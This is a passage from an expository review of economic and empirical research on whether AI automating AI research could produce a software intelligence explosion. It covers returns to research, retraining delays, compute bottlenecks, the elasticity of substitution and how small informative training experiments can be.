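Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the one for language models has a range entirely above 1. The choice of research input can change the estimate by more than the gap between 0.83 and 1.89. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists several measures of research input. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. With his central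 figure of 2.5-fold annual efficiency growth, r is about 1.1 using the company measure and about 4.4 using the sector measure. Counting experiment compute as a research input lowers r to 0.8.

The right measure depends on who produced the efficiency gains. If most came from a few leading companies, the company figure is better. But those companies also use research published elsewhere, and many of their new employees work in sales or administration.

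Ho and Whitfill concluded that the evidence for accelerating returns was suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models probably leave out something important. They called for experiments to measure the returns directly. A reader of their article instead proposed studying the obstacles to automating actual research tasks, such as AI's need for large amounts of data and its difficulty learning on the job.

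### How large could an explosion be?

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research, but the handover itself could cause a large jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much research labour. They estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

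Part of the evidence for this jump is a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from twofold to twentyfold. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software, so the average estimate of fivefold corresponds to a tenfold speed-up in software progress. A simple calculation based on diminishing returns to labour gives fifteenfold. They chose a lower median than most of their methods suggested, partly because less capable AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

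They then ran many simulations with compute held constant and r falling steadily to zero as software approached its limits, which they placed 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. In 57% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate took place within one year. In 18%, at least ten years of progress did. The same amounts of progress took place within four months in 41% and 12% of the simulations, respectively.

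Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. On fixed hardware, all of it has to come from software, which normally supplies only half. Davidson and Houlden compare this increase with the three years of progress between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between the first ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require either a much more distant limit than they expect or an entirely new approach to AI.

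A large jump matters even if r is below 1. Software progress in the simulations begins at one doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up shortens this to 11 days. With r at 0.8 and p at 0.3, each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last. Ignoring any limit on software, the first year would still contain about 19 doublings instead of the usual 4. That is almost five years of progress at the usual pace, although progress would be slowing throughout the year. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't require an explosion in the strict sense of self-sustaining acceleration.

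These forecasts are only as reliable as the estimates that go into them. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader worried that the formal presentation would make people think the numbers meaningfully narrow down what will happen. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific percentages. Still, the simulations show that a year of very rapid progress doesn't depend on extreme assumptions.

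### Does retraining take too long?

If every round of improvement requires a training run of about three months, faster research might make little difference, since the AI researchers would mostly be waiting for their successors to finish training.

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If software becomes twice as efficient, they can train a model of the same quality on half the compute, and so in about half the time. He estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles if retraining isn't needed, and about six times if it is, because one doubling goes into shorter training runs. On this estimate, acceleration continues but takes about 20% longer.

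Retraining has a greater effect in a very fast explosion. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The effect is also greater if AI takes over the research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson's simple model of this case starts with a 100-day run and software progress about ten times as fast as today's. The model reached its singularity in about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it. When the initial run was 30 days, retraining only doubled the time.

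He concluded that an explosion is unlikely to run its course in under ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins. It could take longer than he estimated, because some training steps have to happen in sequence and developers might not be able to shorten training in proportion to the gains in efficiency. But AI researchers could also make it faster by improving a finished model through better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running it, none of which requires a new training run.

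### Are efficiency and capability separate requirements?

The models so far use a single number for AI research labour, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough.

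In Tadepalli's model, research speed is eventually limited by whichever improves more slowly, AI efficiency or AI capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold research back. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, which must exceed 1. The returns to efficiency are the same as r in the simpler models. To estimate how fast efficiency grows, Tadepalli averaged four published rates. Half the weight went to the compute needed to run models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, which fell about 3.2-fold a year. The other three rates concern training, and one counts only improvements that work at any scale of hardware, which totaled 2.6-fold over eleven years. On average, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. With research staff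 growing about 2.4-fold a year, the returns to efficiency are 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The returns to capability are harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon instead. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combined it with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The returns to capability are then

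k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R) = 3.45,

where

- k = 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer;
- s = 0.46 is the share of horizon growth due to software and not to larger training runs;
- g_h = 1.93 is the annual growth rate of the horizon;
- σ = 0.61 is the ease of substitution between research tasks; and
- g_R = 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff (both growth rates are on a logarithmic scale).

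The estimate of 3.45 depends on a value of k that comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks above one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the returns to 1.4. Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli borrowed his value from a model of AI and economic growth, and considered values down to zero, at which extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Setting σ to zero would also lower the returns to about 1.4, and making both changes would lower them to about 0.5, which is below 1.

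To see how such uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on published evidence. The results were as follows:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws in which both returns exceed 1, not the probability of a software explosion. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and the weights he gave each source. The inputs also come from a time when people did most of the research, and they cover different periods. For example, the efficiency figure for running models covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

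A firmer result is that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back an explosion. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of draws. Its growth rate also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring well how quickly frontier AI is becoming more efficient to run would therefore be more useful than further refining the rest of the model.

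Two features of the model limit how far its results apply. In the model, people always keep some tasks, although their share shrinks towards zero, so the model doesn't describe what happens after full automation, which is where Davidson and Houlden start. AI that becomes better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, also counts only as more efficient at it. An explosion driven by superhuman research judgement might therefore begin even when the model gives returns below 1.

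The most important omission, which works in the other direction, is the compute needed for experiments. All the compute in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers. His σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace research compute, and their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. If experiments are essential, both of Tadepalli's conditions could hold and the AI researchers would still have to wait for chips.

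## Can more thinking replace more computing in AI research?

Machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes chips. This is the basis of the compute bottleneck objection to a software explosion. However well a million AI researchers planned their experiments, the number of chips would eventually limit how many they could run. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress on fixed hardware would speed up for a while and then slow down.

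In Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, then argues against that objection. Both sides agree that AI research needs experiments, but they disagree about how many of those experiments better thinking could replace.

### A cap on the pace of research

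Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of compute, both equal to 1 today. The pace of research, as a multiple of today's, is then

[½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights of ½ assume that 1% more labour would currently help as much as 1% more compute. As σ approaches 0, only the scarcer input matters, as in the laboratory that has a thousand ideas but can test only forty. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes K^½ × L^½, which is Greenblatt's formula with slightly different weights.

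To find the effect of unlimited labour, hold K at 1 and let L grow. With σ at 0.5 the pace is 1/(½ + ½/L). Ten times as much labour gives a pace of 1.8, a thousand times as much gives 1.998, and no amount gives more than 2, because the labour term can only shrink to zero. The labour term vanishes in the same way for any σ below 1, which leaves

cap = (½)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When σ is 1 or more, extra labour can raise the pace without limit. The table shows the pace on today's chips. Davidson writes the formula with ρ instead of σ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

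| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | none |

The cap makes little difference at first. With ten times the labour, the pace rises by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 for σ between 0.71 and 1.

### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

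Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* takes its value of σ from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. This gives a cap of about 5. Epoch AI concluded that with a σ this low, any software explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from, but the growth model gives something similar. Suppose that r is 1.2, counting labour and compute together as research input, and that labour becomes unlimited overnight. Research speeds up fivefold, then slows as ideas get harder to find, and returns to today's pace once efficiency has improved sevenfold. If efficiency normally triples each year, the company makes 21 months of progress in about 10 months. With σ at 0.83, the pace returns to today's after a 64-fold improvement,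 and the company makes almost four years of progress in about 13 months. A cap of this kind would prevent an explosion but still allow a large burst of progress.

Epoch AI also found that, among the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each roughly three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments are useful, though not that they are irreplaceable. Epoch AI observed that programming libraries and early AI coding tools had automated much of the research work without dramatically accelerating progress, but the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 has since weakened that point.

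The article acknowledges these weaknesses. It describes the evidence as low in quality, says that no good estimate of σ for AI research exists, and doesn't rule out a value of 1 or more. It concludes that a software explosion is unlikely by default. Epoch AI had already warned in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that its estimates of r treated researchers as the only input and would overstate the case for an explosion if experiments were also essential.

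### Is AI research like a factory?

According to Davidson, economic studies estimate that σ is between about 0.45 and 0.87, which implies caps from about 2 to about 100. He gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

Most of the studies measure short-run effects, and over longer periods σ looks closer to 1. The economist Charles Jones suggested an explanation in 2003. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers eventually find methods that suit the new balance. AI researchers who think very fast might make the same kind of adjustment in days or weeks. This argument assumes that millions of researchers can work productively with a fixed stock of chips, which is much of what the sceptics deny. Factories also buy new machines over decades, whereas a software explosion by definition has no new hardware.

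Davidson's objection about extrapolation is more damaging to Epoch AI's argument. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies typically varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Doubling the researchers on the same chips makes research 1.38 times as fast if σ is 0.71 and 1.41 times as fast if σ is 1. Measurements of research output could hardly detect that difference, yet the first value limits the speedup from adding researchers to about 6 times, while the second implies no limit. The same problem makes it hard to be confident that there is no limit.

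Factory studies also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. Their median estimate was that the second company would progress six times as fast. That is more than the maximum speed-up from unlimited labour if σ is 0.71. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but they are about AI research rather than factories.

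In another reply, he challenges the assumption that the supply of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so labour and experiments both increase. A sceptic can answer that researchers learn mainly from near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs. The largest runs expand to use whatever compute is available, so greater efficiency doesn't increase the number of these experiments.

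Davidson responds that researchers may be able to learn enough from much smaller experiments, and that they can test whether this is true. He adds that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. That argument works only if such experiments were already scarce ten years ago. If researchers were the scarce input then, a growing workforce could have kept progress steady while the surplus of possible experiments ran out.

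Davidson puts more weight on a direct judgement about the cap. He finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A cap of 30 or more would put σ at about 0.83 or higher. He argues that unlimited researchers could shrink their experiments, design them better and optimise all of the company's software, while workers in a washing-machine factory would have few equivalent options. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

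He also points out that AI can improve in ways that need few large experiments, such as building better tools around a finished model. A chip shortage stops progress only if it blocks every route. But an explosion would require at least one of the open routes to stay productive through several orders of magnitude of improvement.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1 and that compute would hold back an explosion only in its later stages. A thousandfold increase in labour would make research about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83, and about 32 times as fast if σ is 1. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10–40%.

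### Which input is scarce today?

The cap also depends on the assumption that labour and compute are equally valuable today. In a LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt objected that this assumption needs its own defence. He imagined a company with today's chips and one employee, Bob, who is as able as a typical researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. Applied to Bob's company with equal weights and σ at 0.71, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences could work only about six times as fast as Bob, a speed that real AI companies already far exceed.

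Davidson answered that equal weights suit real companies but not Bob's. Real companies pay very high salaries for good researchers, who keep asking for more chips, so labour and chips are both still valuable. The arithmetic supports him. If a real company has equal weights and Bob has a ten-thousandth of its labour, the formula puts Bob's pace at about 1/1,900 of the company's. Unlimited labour could then speed Bob up about 10,000-fold.

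Greenblatt's argument from history is harder to answer. Since AlexNet in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If the two inputs are in balance now and σ is 0.71, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they haven't. Davidson found this compelling and became more confident that σ is above 0.83 in the simple formula.

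The historical argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude. To argue against this version of the compute bottleneck, Greenblatt imagined a company staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to run out at exactly the human level. Davidson thought this was the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one.

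### Why does one dataset give opposite answers?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 firm-years (one company in one year). If a company keeps its costs down, its response to prices reveals σ:

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If companies then use ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use a hundred times as much, σ is 2, and if they use about the same amount as before, σ is near 0.

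Whitfill and Wu estimated one version with compute as the input and another with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing a company's research compute by its training compute. The table gives σ for each version. The standard errors, in brackets, allow for errors in the data.

| Data | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
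| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the estimates in the right-hand column can be read as zero. In the full dataset, labour easily replaces compute but can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

The two versions give different results because the price of compute and the price of a near-frontier experiment moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which makes it look easy to substitute compute for labor. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so an experiment as large as the latest run became more expensive. In the data, companies kept running just as many of these experiments, which suggests that extra staff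 couldn't replace them.

That pattern comes partly from how Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute, which companies don't publish. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI's finding that final training runs take only a small share of research and development spending also casts doubt on the ratio. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, it wouldn't distort either version, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

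Other figures are also rough, because the headcounts include sales and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu note that if the compute version were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change σ, but it does so greatly. This favours the near-frontier version, although that version relies more heavily on the assumed ratio.

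The bottom row of the table treats better algorithms as making compute cheaper, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. The paper describes the result as qualitatively similar, but σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 rather than above it. With a standard error of 0.12, the true value could be slightly below or slightly above 1. The near-frontier estimate for all 27 firm-years is also too imprecise to rule out the 0.7 found in manufacturing.

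### When would growth become explosive?

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ implies for a software explosion. They used the same growth model that defines r, but took research input F from the production function:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, φ equals 1 − β in the earlier notation, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so r is λ/(1 − φ). Once AI does the research on fixed hardware, efficiency grows explosively under the following conditions:

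| σ | Condition | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| below 1 | φ > 1 | no value of r is enough unless φ > 1 |

If σ is above 1, labour can fully replace compute, and the threshold for r is the usual 1. If σ equals 1, compute's share of the work stays fixed, so giving labour and compute equal weights raises the threshold to 2. Most estimates of r are below 2, but Davidson and Houlden had already lowered theirs to account for past growth in compute, so the threshold for their estimate is still 1.

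With σ below 1, F eventually stops growing. An explosion would then require φ above 1, which means that each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. But their conditions concern long-run growth, so with σ at 0.91, growth isn't explosive in their sense, even though research could become hundreds of times faster before reaching the cap.

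Davidson's point about experiments needing less compute changes the result for σ below 1. If greater efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments along with the number of AI researchers, F doubles whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is then φ + λ > 1 for every σ. σ matters again if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because their number doesn't rise with efficiency. So whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments may matter more than σ.

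### Which numbers are missing?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what researchers would need to measure. Whitfill and Wu are among the nine economists behind the paper, which calls their earlier findings on σ inconclusive. It breaks the feedback loop into three links and gives each an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself without extra people or chips when

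return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r, the return to research, is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to an increase of roughly 15% per point.

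Almost no direct evidence exists on the gain per point, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from Anthropic's models. The models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that report is probably too high, but even if it is accurate, the gain is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. This is an average over the whole period, and if all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%. In a note presenting the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and intends it as a first draft.

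The gain per point would also fall if experiments became scarce, and σ determines how quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe other ways an acceleration could end. Suppose a model uses half its compute on each of two processes, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute that process needs to zero, the model as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. New algorithms might also work only in larger training runs, in which case better ideas would eventually stop helping until the company had more chips. METR doesn't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

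Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on research staff, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. No public figures exist for the last of these. If a company buys its inputs cost-effectively, each input's share of spending equals its weight in the production function. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the rest, the cap is 2.8 when σ is 0.71 and 7.6 when σ is 0.83. Both are much lower than the caps with equal weights.

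Researchers can't work out σ from a single year's spending shares. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of people would cost less. The cheapest option they propose is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A doubling is probably too small a change for managers to tell whether σ is 0.71 or 1. With a hundred times the labour on the same chips, research would go about 4 times as fast if σ is 0.71 and 10 times as fast if it is 1. AI labour could make an experiment of that size affordable.

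## What do experiments show about the computing that AI research needs?

Suppose a company's chips can complete one full-sized training run every 90 days. In that time, the same chips can test 1,000 ideas if researchers can judge each one from a run a thousandth of full size, but only ten if they need runs a tenth of full size. With only ten tests, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. How much progress AI researchers could make on fixed hardware therefore depends largely on how small an informative experiment can be. Whitfill and Wu's opposite results also depend on experiment size, since they found that labour could replace compute in general but not near-frontier experiments.

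Researchers compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain. If a new method matches the old one's performance with half the compute, its gain is 2. Some methods have the same gain in training runs of every size. Others help little in small runs and a lot in large ones, so a small test can underestimate their gain at larger sizes.

### Advances that work better at scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps greatly at high compute but gives little benefit, or does harm, at low compute. Using published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of a large network for each token. They classed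 both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances had smaller gains, such as about 1.7 for rotary embeddings, a way of representing word order.

They then tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. The table shows the gains over a plain version of the same model.

| Method | Class | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
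| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent methods together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as expected, but still didn't beat the plain version. The compute-independent methods did worse in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by almost half. These results don't support a sharp division between the two classes. Tests on two small models also can't establish what would happen at the frontier, and the evidence for large gains at scale comes from the published results.

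Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. He attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to compute-dependent advances and argues that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate them. If he is right, a software explosion would be harder, because AI researchers would have to find more such advances without extra chips.

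Barnett (2025) estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100, a common data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, could do that much computation in about 11 hours. An advance that took very little compute to find can still become more valuable at scale.

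### Where did past efficiency gains come from?

By one widely used estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular changes. They ran ablations, undoing one improvement at a time in a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same score.

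Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts raised the total to about 76, which left a gap of about 290-fold.

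Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend gives a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and more than 350 at those of 2023.

The other scale-dependent change they identified came in 2022, when researchers discovered that models had been too large for the amount of training data. Correcting the balance multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. The remaining improvements, which work equally well at every scale, multiplied it by 2.6. Together, the changes explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

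A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the older estimate. For very small models, trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

These results also show that measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and never changes the design. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the training runs get larger, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

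Efficiency gains that came from larger training runs make r, the returns to software research, look higher than it would be for a company with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but they acknowledge that a fuller account would allow for scale-dependence. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

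Counting only the improvements that work at every scale, which would give growth of about 9% a year, is too strict. If a company with today's chips found a design as good as the transformer, it would immediately get the full gain at today's scale. It would miss only the later growth in that gain, like the rise from 77-fold to more than 350-fold, which required larger training runs but no new discovery.

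The figure of 3,360 depends on extending a trend from tiny models to runs of 10^22 FLOP. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

They warn that some algorithms might do worse in small runs and better in large ones, so researchers with little compute would throw them away. The transformer wasn't one of these, since it was already ahead in their small runs and its lead was growing. But the historical record can't show how many good ideas small tests have missed, because nobody went on to use them.

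### How small can an informative experiment be?

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute each original paper reported or implied. The table gives some examples, with the time one H100 running at full speed would need for each.

| Innovation | Year | Experiments (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 11 hours |
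| RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 38 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 7 days |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 12 years |

About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips at once because their purpose was to coordinate large clusters.

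Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median requirement in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about 12 days at full speed. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete about 1,250 projects of this size a year if it used the chips for nothing else. If nine out of ten failed, it would have about 125 successes, compared with the 36 in Barnett's catalogue, which spans a decade.

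The true requirement could be higher, because Barnett counted only successful, published work and often missed later tests at larger scale. It could also be lower, because the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to use less.

More recent work suggests that researchers can learn more from small runs than they usually do. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models often give unreliable predictions about larger ones mainly because researchers tune their hyperparameters poorly. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training, and small models are much more sensitive to them than larger ones. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see how performance changed with scale. The pattern was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with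 256.

The smallest models had 4 million parameters and each trained in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs would take that chip less than eleven days. Lourie and colleagues used this method to work out where to put the normalisation layers in a transformer, which had taken the field years to settle. But their largest test model had only 268 million parameters, and they advise against relying on exact numerical predictions for much larger ones. They also expect research on training data to need different methods. Poor tuning may partly explain why results seemed to depend on scale in other small tests, including those of Sanderson and colleagues.

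Choices about training data also carry over imperfectly from small models to larger ones. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several ways of choosing training examples on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The best two methods on the smaller model swapped places on the larger one, and the third-best fell to fifth.

Researchers can handle this uncertainty by testing in stages. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), an automated system searches for better training methods by testing candidates on small subsets of the data, and gives full training only to those that pass. Five searches for language-model training methods took thousands of GPU-hours in total. A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish 5,000 GPU-hours of work in five hours. Some methods discovered on very small models also work on frontier models. The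 Muon optimiser, an improved method for adjusting a model during training, came from a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters as fast as possible. Developers later used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### The argument from scarcer near-frontier experiments

Part of the measured algorithmic progress came from running existing algorithms at larger scale, so the discovery of new algorithms could have slowed without showing up in the figures. This scale-dependence weakens Davidson's argument, published by Forethought, that near-frontier experiments can't be essential because algorithmic progress continued as they became scarcer.

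Barnett's data also support Davidson's conclusion. The compute used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Over five years at those rates, the experiments would become about eleven times smaller relative to the training runs. Researchers evidently didn't need to scale their experiments in proportion to the largest run.

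Josephson replied to Davidson that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than a few years ago. He thinks experiments of this size are often large enough to identify compute-dependent advances. This is compatible with Barnett's trend, because experiments can grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the largest runs.

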